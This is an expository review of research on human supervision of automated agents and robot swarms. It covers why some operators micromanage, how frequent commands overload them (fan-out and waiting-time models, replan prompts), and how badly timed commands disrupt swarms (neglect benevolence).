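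Participants in the aircraft game could come to command the agent more and more because they wrongly blame it for hits. Suppose a participant glances at the agent for a few seconds and flies into a weapon's range. They remember the agent's odd turn, decide that it needs closer supervision and send it more waypoints, which leaves even less time for their own aircraft. Every further hit would then seem to confirm that the agent needed watching. This explanation extends Parakh and Feigh's result, since the naval players decided only how many aircraft to send to each region and couldn't steer them. Nobody has tested the extension by recording waypoints, but it would explain how a participant could command excessively without an unusual desire for control.

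### What personality can explain

Lee's pasteurization experiments provide the strongest evidence that operators differ in lasting ways. The individual biases in the model corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation. In the last of the four experiments, operators also checked automation more often when they didn't trust it. *When robots reshape teams* (Spenceley and Mehta, 2026) cites earlier work in which people who generally trusted robots less interfered with them more and monitored them more closely.

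Psychologists call this general attitude propensity to trust, and measure it with a questionnaire before a person has used the machine. It should matter most at the start, when the operator knows little about the agent, and less as evidence accumulates. A trusting disposition doesn't necessarily make people careless. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) gave people a questionnaire on how complacent they were about automation, then had them monitor an automated system of constant reliability. The complacent group detected 53.4% of its failures, while the others detected 18.7%. So we can't assume that distrustful people command more because they notice more failures.

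Locus of control is a broader trait. People with an internal locus believe that what happens to them depends mostly on their own actions, while people with an external locus put it down to luck, circumstances or other people. Desire for control concerns what a person wants rather than what they believe, so an operator may want to be in charge and still think the result is mostly luck. Either trait could plausibly lead to micromanagement. Someone with an internal locus might blame themselves for every missed target, and someone with a strong desire for control might dislike watching an agent choose.

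In *Assisted Driving of a Mobile Remote Presence System*, Takayama and colleagues (2011) measured locus of control in 24 people and had them steer a robot through an obstacle course, with and without software that helped them avoid collisions. Locus of control and gaming experience both affected how fast people finished. The experimenters decided when the software helped, so the study doesn't show whether either factor affects who would switch it off.

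*Individual Differences and Team Qualities to Measure in a Human-AI Teaming Testbed* (Asiala and McCarthy, 2024) recommends that researchers record locus of control and the "Big Five" personality traits when people work with AI. One of the five is conscientiousness, described as a high level of care and a deep sense of responsibility. A very conscientious operator might micromanage the agent, but might just as plausibly take great care of their own aircraft. The paper's evidence comes mostly from teams of people, including a meta-analysis in which conscientiousness was related to performance only in professional teams and emotional stability only in student teams. Bowers and colleagues wonder whether the traits behind micromanagement are common among people who choose high-stakes careers, but a sample of students and faculty from one university may not be able to answer that.

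Bowers and colleagues measured participants' propensity to trust before the game to balance the groups, but they don't report whether people who scored low on it steered the agent more. They asked about trust in this particular agent only after the fourth round, when answers could reflect how the game had gone. For example, a participant who had just lost an aircraft might trust the agent less because of the loss.

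### How control shifts from move to move

Someone may be content to delegate one minute and want control the next, and a stable trait can't explain that change. *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) studied such changes with hand-and-brain chess, in which two partners share every move. The "brain" names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the "hand" decides which knight to move and where. On each turn, players chose a role and a chess program called Maia took the other.

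The chess program Maia imitates human players, including their mistakes, and the researchers set it to the strength of an intermediate club player. Eight members of a chess club, from novices to advanced players, each teamed up with it for one full game against a computer opponent of about their own strength. One partner, the brain, gives a coarse instruction and the other, the hand, settles the details, so the player shares control with the program in either role. A player who switched roles therefore wanted a different kind of control, but not necessarily more of it.

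The players made 381 choices, not counting first moves and positions that were already won or lost. They chose hand 192 times and brain 189 times, and switched roles from the previous turn 133 times. Positions before a switch were slightly more critical to the game's outcome, averaging 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.044 when players kept the same role (p = 0.04). Players' eyes also ranged more widely over the board before a switch, which suggests they were weighing up more.

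The moves that followed a switch were a little worse, losing an average of 43 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) compared with 33 for other moves (p = 0.008). The difference was much the same whichever role the player switched to.

The comparison doesn't establish that switching harms play, because it doesn't adjust for how tense the position was. A tense position can make a player reconsider the role and also make a good move harder to find. The tests also treat the 381 choices as independent, although they come from only eight people. The longest game lasted 115 moves, so one player must have supplied at least a fifth of the data. That player could have produced much of the pattern alone by switching often and playing loosely.

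The interviews after the games are more informative about motives. Players often chose to play hand when there were many possible moves or they didn't know what to do, because Maia then narrowed the options for them. They preferred to play brain when a valuable piece was in danger or they feared a blunder, because they could make sure the right piece moved. A difficult position could therefore lead a player to choose either role, depending on whether they had a plan. A participant in the aircraft game might likewise leave the agent alone when the map looks confusing, but take control when the agent heads straight for a weapon.

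Some players followed a general preference for one role rather than reacting to the moment. One favoured brain throughout to reduce risk, while another took hand unless they had a specific move in mind. Others kept more control after Maia made moves they disliked, which is consistent with research on trust. But some took an unexpected move as a sign that Maia had seen something they hadn't.

Players were poor at predicting their own behaviour. Before the game, seven of the eight said they would rather be the brain with a partner of similar strength, and opinions were evenly split for much stronger or weaker partners. Only three played as they had said they would. The mismatch may look worse than it was, because the researchers didn't tell players how strong Maia was, so it was unclear which stated preference applied. Still, a questionnaire about how much control people want may be a poor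 way to predict who will micromanage.

Software didn't do much better. Nargund and colleagues trained a model to predict switches from players' gaze, facial expressions and the state of the game, and its best accuracy was 64.7%. Players kept the same role in about 65% of the choices used for the model, so always guessing "no switch" would have been right about as often. The comparison is approximate because the model was tested on one-second slices of each turn, not whole turns.

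### Which explanations fit the seven micromanagers?

Bowers and colleagues tested none of these explanations on the seven. Some fit their behaviour better than others.

If most people value control for its own sake, that preference alone can't explain why about one in eight gave up so much for it. Algorithm aversion doesn't fully explain it either, because people who dislike a machine's errors usually seem content with a little control. Critical moments can explain why someone sets many waypoints in a short time, but the seven *strongly preferred* to micromanage, which suggests a habit.

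The feedback between trust and use seems the most promising explanation. It predicts that some people who start out unremarkably will drift to full manual control, and the pasteurization operators who kept control until the plant failed show how persistent the habit can become. It doesn't explain why the seven neglected their own aircraft, but misplaced blame or overload might. Personality or habits from outside the laboratory could determine who begins this drift, since experienced users of software agents supervise them differently from beginners. A system's default settings also influence how often operators want it to consult them.

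Some of this could be checked with the data from the aircraft game. If propensity to trust matters, the seven should have scored lower on the questionnaire they filled in before playing. But with only seven people in one group, this test could easily miss a small or moderate difference. A better test would follow each participant from the first round. If the trust explanation is right, the people who commanded most should have steered early and seldom let the agent fly itself long enough to judge it. If they were reacting to mistakes, they should have started setting waypoints after the agent took damage or wandered into a corner.

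## How does frequent intervention overload an operator?

The simplest explanation for why an operator's own aircraft does worse when they command an agent often is lack of time. Distrust might explain the frequent commands, but it doesn't explain this effect. While operators work on a command they aren't watching anything else, and afterwards they need a moment to pick up the other task again. The few seconds they lose hardly matter if this happens once a minute, but matter a great deal if it happens every eight seconds.

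### What one command costs

Clicking a waypoint takes perhaps a second, but the click is only the last step. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, a study of how people direct several simulated robots at once, suggest that each interaction has four parts:

1. The operator looks over the robots and picks one that needs attention.
2. They recall what that robot was doing and what its problem is.
3. They work out what it should do next.
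4. They enter the command.

In Olsen and Wood's experience, when an operator has several robots, entering the command is a minor part of the time an intervention takes, so better controls would save little time. A careful operator will also check afterwards that the agent is doing what they meant.

After intervening, the operator has to return to their own duties. A participant in the aircraft game would have to find their own aircraft on the map, see what had changed and remember where they were taking it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, call this recovery "cognitive reorientation". They tracked the cursors of people supervising four simulated aircraft, and could tell which aircraft a person was working on, but not when that person understood its situation again. How long reorientation takes is therefore uncertain,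 although it probably takes some time.

Suppose each command takes an operator 4 seconds, from noticing the need for it to checking the result. An operator who gives a command every 40 seconds spends 10% of their time on the agent, and one who gives a command every 8 seconds spends 50%. If the operator also needs 2 seconds to reorient after each command, the time left for their own aircraft is 34 of every 40 seconds (85%) in the first case and 2 of every 8 (25%) in the second. If reorienting takes 4 seconds, the time left falls to 80% in the first case and to zero in the second.

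An operator can spend less time switching by giving commands in batches. Giving five commands in a row every 40 seconds still takes up half the operator's time, but the operator has to switch back to their own aircraft only once, which leaves 18 of the 40 seconds for useful work instead of 10. The drawback is that nobody watches that aircraft for 20 seconds at a stretch, so whether batching is safer than spreading commands out depends on how long the aircraft can fly safely unattended.

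### How many agents can one person handle?

Researchers at Brigham Young University turned this into a simple formula. It measures neglect tolerance by neglect time (NT), the expected time an agent can run alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to bring performance back up. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) uses neglect tolerance to work out how much free time an operator has for other tasks.

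An agent that needs attention for IT seconds and then runs alone for NT seconds has a cycle of NT + IT seconds. The operator is busy for only IT seconds of each cycle, and could use the rest to attend to other agents of the same kind. The largest number that fits into one cycle is called fan-out:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

With an interaction time of 4 seconds and a neglect time of 36 seconds, fan-out is 36/4 + 1 = 10. If the neglect time is 4 seconds, fan-out is 2. An operator who also flies their own aircraft has to count it as one of those two. If it needs as much attention as the agent does, the two take up all of the operator's time, leaving none for switching between them or handling anything unexpected.

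At one extreme, a car needs almost constant steering, so nobody can drive two at once. At the other, a factory robot might take a day to set up and then run for months, so one person could look after many.

Neglect time depends partly on the operator. Olsen and Wood first tried to measure it by placing a simulated robot at a random location, giving it a random goal, and timing how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. These times were consistently longer than the time people actually left the robots alone. Videotapes showed users turning a robot away from a dead end well before it got there. Users also set nearby goals they thought the robot could manage, because they often didn't trust it to sort out small problems by itself.

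Olsen and Wood therefore switched to measuring *activity time*, the time from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. On this measure, a distrustful operator lowers fan-out just as a worse robot would. If an agent could fly alone for 36 seconds but its operator interrupts after 4, the operator gets only as much free time as a much less capable agent would allow.

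Interrupting early can save time by steering a robot away from a dead end. It is wasteful only if the robot would have managed without help or the operator had something more urgent to do.

The fan-out formula also overestimates how many robots one operator can handle, because it treats interaction time as fixed. Olsen and Wood expect interaction time to grow with the number of robots, since the operator has to look over more robots before choosing one and remember more situations.

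### Agents that wait for attention

The formula has a second optimistic assumption, that the operator turns to each agent the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell point out that an agent may have to wait, either because the operator is busy with another one or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem. They add the waiting time, WT, to the interaction time:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

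In the example with a fan-out of 10, an average wait of 5 seconds, slightly longer than the interaction itself, would halve the number of agents that one person can handle (36/9 + 1 = 5).

To measure how long real waits were, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most with military or flying experience, supervise four simulated aircraft on bombing missions. The aircraft followed planned routes, and the operators dealt with unexpected changes in two half-hour sessions, one with seven changes and one with thirteen. Three people used each of four versions of the display. The simplest was a table of times. Another showed the schedule as a timeline, a third added warnings about busy periods ahead and suggestions for avoiding them, and the last armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

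Aircraft waited an average of 264 seconds because the operator hadn't noticed they needed attention, compared with 35 seconds because the operator was dealing with another aircraft. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of waiting time in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. Including waiting time lowered the busier session's estimated fan-out, the number of aircraft one operator can control, by between 36% (with automatic firing) and 67%, depending on the display.

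When the people who got warnings and suggestions had no specific task to do, they unexpectedly fixated on smoothing out predicted busy periods by asking to change attack times. Following a suggestion removed one conflict but sometimes created another. According to Cummings and Mitchell, these operators lost track of their aircraft while they tried to perfect the schedule, and then faced long queues late in the session, when several difficult changes were needed.

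The seven micromanagers had similar trouble, but here it started with operators following the computer's advice rather than with distrust. Someone can intervene too much simply because there is always something to improve, and each improvement looks worthwhile on its own.

With only three people per display, though, one operator who obsessively reworked the schedule could have produced much of the effect. Unnoticed waiting didn't differ significantly between the four displays overall (p = 0.144), and the clearest contrast was between the suggestions and the automatic firing in the busier session (p = 0.046). The explanation also fits the measurements a little awkwardly, because Cummings and Mitchell counted a wait as unnoticed only if the operator was doing nothing else at the time, which should have excluded time visibly spent on the schedule. The fall in fan-out is also a calculation, because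 everyone supervised exactly four aircraft.

### What operators stop watching

Giving coarser commands frees the operator's attention but doesn't guarantee that they will notice when the agent needs help. Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007), in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, had 16 people guide a simulated robot through a maze while solving as many sums as they could. They either steered the robot by hand or set waypoints for it to follow. The robot occasionally got stuck, and without an alarm, people took significantly longer to notice that it had stopped when it had been following waypoints. With a beep and a flashing icon, the difference disappeared.

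In this case people neglected the robot and attended to their other work, the reverse of what the seven micromanagers did. Both behaviors make sense if a person can closely follow only one demanding task at a time. An operator who commands less therefore won't necessarily do better overall, because they may miss different things.

People can also change their strategy before they become overloaded. In another of the experiments, 23 people each directed three robots to a series of goals. Goodrich and colleagues used a model to predict the team's results from how performance changed with neglect and interaction. The model assumed operators would attend to each robot in turn. In the most complicated world, robots steered by hand couldn't be left alone long enough for that, so the model predicted poor results for teams with two or three of them.

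The operators did better than the model had predicted because they stopped attending to each robot in turn. They spread the robots out, guided whichever one was near a goal, and ignored goals that were far from any robot. Goodrich and colleagues compare this to "zone defense" in team sports. Leaving some work undone reduced the harm from a workload that would have overwhelmed a more diligent operator. Micromanagers may differ from other operators as much in their unwillingness to do this as in the number of commands they send.

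### More prompts, more work

The arithmetic suggests more frequent interventions should raise workload and lower performance. Two experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested a similar prediction in a simulation where one person supervises a mixed team of unmanned vehicles that must find targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones.

The operator decides which tasks belong in the overall plan, such as searching a particular area, but doesn't steer the vehicles. Each vehicle bids for a task according to how much it would add to the value of that vehicle's own plan, and the highest bidder gets it. Cummings, How and colleagues found in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* that people who guided the planning software improved the system's performance by up to 50%, though they made no significant difference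 to tasks that needed fast, precise calculation.

The software can produce a new plan for four vehicles and ten tasks in less than a second, far faster than anyone can judge it, so somebody has to decide how often the operator should review new plans. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) compared intervals of 30, 45 and 120 seconds. At each interval, if the software had a plan that it rated better than the current one, a button turned green and a sound played. The operator could then compare the two plans and accept, reject or try to modify the new one. Operators could also request a new plan at any other time.

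More frequent prompts raised operators' workload and lowered the whole system's performance. Each review took time that the operator could have spent identifying targets or creating search tasks. Because the experimenters set the intervals between prompts, this result is better evidence of cause and effect than anything in the aircraft game.

Some operators ignored the prompts and imposed rapid replans of their own, which increased their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity. Those who went along with the software did better with less work. The operators who ignored the prompts were the closest to micromanagers in this experiment, but nobody assigned them to replan so often, and they may have done it because they were already falling behind. Experience with video games may also have mattered, because people who had it tended to cooperate more with the software.

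Overload may not be the only reason for the poorer results. Some systems perform better if the operator waits before giving the next command, a property called neglect benevolence. Rapid replanning could therefore have disrupted the vehicles' work even if the operator was not overloaded.

### When operators set the pace

About a third of the operators had ignored the preset intervals between prompts, so the researchers added a dial for changing them. In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012), 29 people could choose any interval between 1 and 360 seconds, or turn the prompts off. Each person did three 15-minute missions, with the interval initially set to 30, 45 or 120 seconds, in varying order. All of them had used the simulation before, without the dial.

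They used it in 54 of the 87 missions, or 62%. Two people never used it, and nine others used it in only one of their three missions. For seven of those nine, it was the mission that started at 120 seconds.

| Starting interval | Operators who never changed it | Median of average intervals | Mean of average intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 of 29 | 30 seconds | 65 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 13 of 29 | 45 seconds | 70 seconds |
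| 120 seconds | 8 of 29 | 93 seconds | 102 seconds |

The averages leave out ten missions in which someone turned the prompts off. In the missions that started at 30 or 45 seconds, the median operator kept the starting interval, while a minority chose much longer ones and pulled the mean up. The starting interval worked as a default, so whoever sets it partly decides how often the software prompts operators, even if operators are free to change it.

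The default had less influence on what operators did. The average time between their replans didn't differ significantly with the starting interval (p = 0.466), but the standard deviation was 6.5 seconds in missions that started at 30 seconds and 13 seconds in those that started at 120. Operators all replanned quickly when the software prompted them often, but when it started out prompting them rarely, some still replanned quickly and others took longer.

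Workload no longer differed either, measured by the share of time operators were busy or by operators' own ratings. In the earlier experiment, shorter fixed intervals had made people busier. Clare and colleagues conclude that operators used the dial to keep their workload manageable. That is plausible, but operators replanned about equally often whatever setting they started from, so similar workloads aren't surprising.

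Performance still depended on where the interval started. Operators found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time when it started at 30 seconds. They destroyed the most hostile targets when it started at 45 seconds. The area they searched didn't differ significantly.

Overload can't easily explain the worse results at 30 seconds if operators replanned equally often and were equally busy. The average prompting interval during a mission also didn't correlate with any performance measure, although we would expect a correlation if frequent prompts did harm throughout the mission. The harm might have come early, before people adjusted the dial. The prompts might also have distracted people who didn't respond to them, since a sound can break someone's concentration without adding to their recorded busy time. Clare and colleagues describe the missions as different but similar in difficulty,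 and don't say whether everyone played the same mission at a given starting interval. If everyone did, a slightly harder mission could also explain part of the effect.

Another weakness is that the statistical tests treat the 87 missions as independent, although 29 people flew three each. This probably doesn't seriously undermine the differences in performance, because everyone flew at all three starting intervals, and a test that compared each person with themselves would normally be more sensitive. The finding that workload didn't differ is more doubtful, because a more sensitive test might have detected a difference that this one missed.

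The conference paper *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, by Maere, Clare and Cummings, seems to describe the same experiment. It reports that with more replanning overall, the team destroyed more targets but tracked them less well. Whether that is an improvement depends on the relative value of destroying and tracking targets.

### Prompts are not waypoints

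Neither experiment tested what the micromanagers did. Reviewing a plan means judging the work of a whole team of vehicles, which is slow but infrequent. In the aircraft game, sending a waypoint is a small decision that leads directly to another, because the operator then has to decide where the agent goes afterwards. Ignoring a prompt doesn't create further decisions like this, because the vehicles continue with the last plan the operator approved.

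Prompts have the disadvantage that the software, not the operator, determines when they appear. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* describes office assistant programs that could reschedule their users' meetings but couldn't keep asking whether the user would be on time, because the questions were disruptive and time-consuming. An operator sending a waypoint can at least wait until their own aircraft is safe. The MIT results may therefore overstate the harm from commands that operators choose to give, or understate it if steering is harder to stop than reviewing.

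### How busy is too busy?

Operators can be overloaded even when they have some free time. According to Cummings and Mitchell, several earlier studies found that performance got significantly worse when operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell didn't test this limit themselves.

Waits can become long well before an operator is busy 100% of the time, because demands don't arrive evenly. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, demands arrive at random and each takes a varying amount of time. The average wait is the average time per demand multiplied by the ratio of the operator's busy time to idle time. If each demand takes 4 seconds on average, the average wait is 4 seconds when the operator is busy 50% of the time, about 9 seconds at 70%, and 36 seconds at 90%.

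In this model, waits rise slowly at first and then steeply, with no sudden change at 70%. The point at which they become unacceptable depends on how long the task can wait. A nine-second wait hardly matters for a vehicle searching an empty field, but could easily be too long for an aircraft about to enter a weapon's range.

The frequent commander, who spends 4 of every 8 seconds on the agent, is busy 50% of the time and reaches the 70% limit if their own aircraft takes another 20%. Reorienting should also count as being busy, and the 2 seconds it takes after each command bring them to 75% before they do anything for their own aircraft.

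Being busy doesn't by itself mean an operator is performing poorly. In the 2012 experiment, the 16 operators who had taken part in an earlier study with the same simulation were somewhat busier than the others (p = 0.061) and covered somewhat more ground (p = 0.052). Both differences just miss the usual threshold for significance, but the extra work may have let these operators search a larger area. Spending 60% of the time on useful tasks is better than spending it correcting an agent that would have managed without help.

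What a command specifies affects how soon the operator has to give the next one. *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010), a master's thesis from the same laboratory, reports an experiment in which 30 people set goals for planning software. They changed the goals less often and had more spare mental capacity when they could select several at once. When they could select only one, they did better at individual goals, such as finding new targets, but sometimes broke mission rules, for instance by destroying a target without permission.

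### Too little to do

Operators in both MIT experiments generally didn't wait the full 120 seconds between replans, even though commands take so much time. Of the 29 people who could change that interval, 21 did. Clare and colleagues suggest that they may have been bored.

They didn't measure boredom, and there are other explanations. Two minutes is a long time in a 15-minute mission, and an operator who had just found a hostile target would have had good reason to replan at once, regardless of the time. The recordings could help settle this, because replans that respond to events should cluster just after new targets appear, while replans from boredom should cluster in quiet periods.

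Cummings and Mitchell note that boredom and complacency can reduce situation awareness, just as a heavy workload can. Automatic firing left their operators with less to do by hand, yet they were still slow enough to notice problems that their estimated capacity fell by a third. The group that fixated on the schedule did so when it had nothing more specific to do. Spare time may have led them to intervene, and intervening then took up time they needed later. If boredom leads some people to micromanage, a more capable agent won't necessarily stop them, because it will leave them with even less to do.

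## Can too many commands make the agent itself perform worse?

Too many commands can make an agent perform worse if it needs time to settle after each one. This can happen even when the operator has attention to spare, because they can send a new command while the agent is still responding to the last one. Most of the evidence comes from robot swarms, which are large groups of simple robots that coordinate by reacting to their neighbours. No central computer tells each robot where to go, so a command to the group takes effect gradually.

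### How a swarm settles

In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012), Walker, Nunnally and colleagues simulated 40 wheeled robots searching an open area 100 metres square. The operator could broadcast a heading to all of them at once. But each robot's sense of direction was often wrong by tens of degrees, so the robots set off in different directions after the same command.

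To correct this, each robot changed its heading every two seconds to the average of its own heading and those of the neighbours it could sense, up to 4 metres away. Suppose three robots in a row set off at 60, 90 and 150 degrees, and the outer two can each sense only the middle one. After one round of averaging, their headings are 75, 100 and 120 degrees. After three rounds, they are about 93, 99 and 104. If all three could sense one another, they would agree on 100 degrees after one round, so a tightly connected swarm settles faster.

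The robots keep driving while they settle on a heading. At the swarm's speed of half a metre per second, two robots that start side by side and drive at right angles to each other are out of range in under six seconds, and then neither can correct the other directly. Each new heading command brings the errors back and restarts the averaging. An operator who sends headings faster than the swarm can settle keeps pushing robots apart, and the swarm may split into smaller groups. In this search, a target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at the same time, so a group of five could drive over a target without it being counted.

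### When a later command gets there sooner

Walker and colleagues introduced the term *neglect benevolence* for this benefit of waiting. Neglect tolerance, by contrast, assumes that an agent does worse the longer the operator ignores it.

Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, gave the idea a formal definition. Suppose a machine is heading for one goal when the operator learns of a new one, and the aim is to reach the new goal as soon as possible. If the operator waits *t* seconds before sending the command, and the machine then takes *S*(*t*) seconds to settle at the new goal, the total time is

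*T*(*t*) = *t* + *S*(*t*)

The system shows neglect benevolence if *T*(*t*) is lowest at some *t* greater than zero. Every second of waiting adds a second to the total, so waiting reduces the total only if it shortens the settling time by more than the length of the wait.

For example, suppose a robot on a line starts at position 0 and heads for 10, closing the remaining distance at 10% per second, so it slows down as it gets closer. The operator learns immediately that the goal should be 5.

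If the operator sends the new goal at once, the distance left after *t* seconds is 5e^(−0.1*t*), which falls to 0.1 when *t* = 10 ln 50, or about 39 seconds. If the operator waits, the robot's position is 10(1 − e^(−0.1*t*)), which reaches 5 when *t* = 10 ln 2, or about 7 seconds. The operator can then tell the robot to stay there, and it stops immediately because it has no momentum in this example. Waiting saves about 32 seconds because a robot heading for 10 is still moving quickly when it passes 5, whereas a robot heading for 5 moves very slowly near the end.

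The timing has to be fairly exact. A command after 5 seconds gives a total of 29 seconds, and one after 9 seconds gives 31. By 11 seconds the robot has overshot so far that the total is back to 39 seconds, and any later command is worse than one sent at the start.

### What the proof covers

In *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, Sycara (2016) summarizes the 2014 result, which she co-authored, as a proof that all stable linear time-invariant systems show neglect benevolence. A system is linear if its rate of change is a weighted sum of its current state and the operator's input, time-invariant if those weights stay the same, and stable if it settles when nobody disturbs it. The robot on the line is a simple example, and a group of robots that move into formation by averaging their positions can be another.

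In *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms*, Li, Nam and colleagues describe the proof as covering all linear time-invariant systems, stable or not. It probably covers only stable systems, since a system that never settles has no settling time to shorten.

By Sycara's definition, a system shows neglect benevolence if there is at least one state in which giving the command at once makes performance worse, so "all" in the result doesn't mean that waiting usually helps. If the new goal for the robot on the line were −5 or 15, the operator should send it immediately. Waiting helps when the old command is already moving the machine towards the new goal, or through a state from which the new goal is easier to reach.

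To find the best moment for a command, an algorithm has to predict how long the swarm would take to converge if the command came at different times, then choose the time with the lowest total. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues, 2018) calls this algorithm complex and suggests that a rougher estimate may be enough in practice, based on the time since the operator last intervened, how accurately the swarm is following its intended direction, and how well it is holding together.

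Badly timed commands can cause large losses in simulation. In one of Sycara's examples, an immediate command split the swarm and only four robots reached the goal, whereas all of them reached it when the command came later. In another, where robots had to change formation, the best time for the command was after 20.6 seconds, and 10.0 seconds was too early. Some deadlines can be met only if the operator waits. The robot on the line would miss a 30-second deadline if the operator redirected it during the first four seconds. Thome (2014), in a student poster also called *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, reports a successful demonstration with TurtleBots, small wheeled research robots.

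### Operators who had to wait

The mathematics shows that waiting can help, but it doesn't show that real operators lose much by commanding too soon. Walker and colleagues had 21 people each guide the simulated swarm through three searches. One search had no communication delay. Another had a 10-second delay in each direction, so operators saw a command's effect 20 seconds after giving it. The third had the same delay, but the display predicted where each robot would be.

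| Condition | Commands per search | Connectivity | Targets found (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay with prediction | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

Connectivity here measures how tightly the robots are linked, and is zero when the swarm has split. It was significantly higher in both delayed conditions (p < 0.001). Walker and colleagues explain that the delay made operators wait to see what a command had done before sending another, which gave the swarm time to stabilize. They take this as considerable support for neglect benevolence. Because the experimenters imposed the delay, the result is reasonable evidence that slower commanding kept the robots together.

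The experiment is much weaker evidence that slower commanding improved the search. Operators sent the most commands and found the most targets when there was no delay. The delay slowed people down, but it also meant they saw where the robots had been 10 seconds earlier. The prediction removed much of the problem of outdated positions. With it, people sent about a third fewer commands than without a delay and found only one target fewer, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.467). The extra commands may have achieved little, but they did not measurably harm the result. A better test would give operators up-to-date information and still make them wait.

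Operators also had to decide when to use a second command, which pushed apart robots closer than 1.5 metres and pulled in those farther than 3 metres from their neighbours. The swarm didn't do this automatically because the extra movement made it harder for robots to judge one another's headings. Operators could either let the headings settle first or pull the group together early.

Walker and colleagues divided the searches into thirds by how often the operator followed a heading command with the spacing command. In the third where operators did this most often, the swarm was better connected but strayed further from the intended heading (p = 0.011). In the third where they did it least often, the robots agreed on a heading after 74% of commands, but groups of six or more robots covered less ground (p = 0.040). The number of targets found didn't differ between the thirds.

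So two quite different ways of timing commands did about equally well. With only 21 searches in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference. People also chose their own strategy, so each may have picked the one that suited them. The best waiting time may also depend on the operator's goal, even for one swarm. An operator who needs an accurate heading should wait longer before spacing the robots out than one who needs to keep them together.

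### Can people learn the right moment?

Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, tested timing more directly. Operators had to divert a swarm into a new formation while it was still moving into another, and the experimenters compared the moment each operator chose with the best possible one. Operators learned to approximate the best timing, and could do better with displays that showed the quantities the robots were averaging to reach agreement.

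The displays probably helped because a swarm is hard to interpret while it changes formation. Sycara points out that people recognize a group partly by its members moving together, and robots changing formation give few such cues. An operator can't easily tell that the swarm is passing close to the shape it will need next.

Participants in the 2015 experiment still made errors, and Li and colleagues report that they almost always gave the command before the best moment. They may have been impatient, or believed that a prompt response must be better, or they may have been sensibly cautious. For the robot on the line, a command sent too early is never worse than one sent at the start, but a command sent too late can be much worse. Someone unsure of the best moment therefore has good reason to act a little early.

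### How much influence should an operator have?

In *Human-Swarm Interaction*, Kolling, Sycara and colleagues had 32 people direct between 50 and 200 simulated robots in a search. Simple autonomous swarms did better than the human operators in open spaces, but people adapted better to complicated layouts with obstacles. The comparison doesn't separate the number of commands from their quality, so the operators in open spaces may simply have given worse directions than the robots' own rules did.

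Researchers at Brigham Young University proposed in *Moderating Influence as a Design Principle for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Ashcraft, 2019) that human input is useless if it has too little influence over a swarm and destructive if it has too much. With a moderate amount of influence, the swarm should be able to benefit from good commands without suffering much from bad ones.

Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall tested this in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, using a simulated colony of 100 robots that chooses a site the way honeybees choose a nest. Robots explore from a central hub, return to report what they found, and recruit others to assess the same site. When enough robots are assessing a site, those at the hub start signalling for it. The colony commits to the site once every robot at the hub is signalling.

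The operator influenced the colony by placing beacons on a map. Each beacon lasted about seven seconds, attracted nearby explorers and called some robots out of the hub. Thirty-six people took part, in three groups of 12. One group could have eight beacons active at once and another only one. The third could also have only one, and a program limited how many robots the operator could call out in any direction before others returned. Everyone did three missions of up to about 16 minutes: one with accurate information about the sites; one with a map that left out some sites, including the best; and one with mostly wrong quality ratings.

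| Missions in which the colony chose the best site | Accurate map | Sites missing | Wrong ratings | All missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to eight beacons | 6 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 25 of 36 |
| One beacon | 11 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 22 of 36 |
| One beacon, limited by program | 9 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 18 of 36 |

Without human input, the colony chose the best site in 34% of simulations. All three groups did better than that, so commands helped overall. Some of the improvement must have come from the map, which gave people information the robots didn't have.

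More operator influence seems to have hurt performance when the map was accurate. Four of the six failures with eight beacons happened because the colony never settled on a site. Ashcraft and colleagues observed that operators could prevent agreement by constantly placing beacons over one site or many, which overrode the colony's own way of deciding. Something similar happens when a flock receives heading commands too quickly. An operator who knew exactly which site was best could also prevent agreement by constantly placing beacons over it.

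When the map was incomplete or wrong, the people with eight beacons did best. They explored more and checked the map's information. Too little influence could also stop the colony from settling, because an operator with one restricted beacon sometimes couldn't break a tie between two similar sites.

These results only partly support the idea of a middle range. The amount of influence had no significant effect by itself (p = 0.29), but its effect depended on the quality of the information (p = 0.024). With 12 missions per condition, even the difference on the accurate map (11 successes with one beacon, 6 with eight) was not significant. The experiment also tested only one and eight beacons, so it couldn't show that a number in between would be best.

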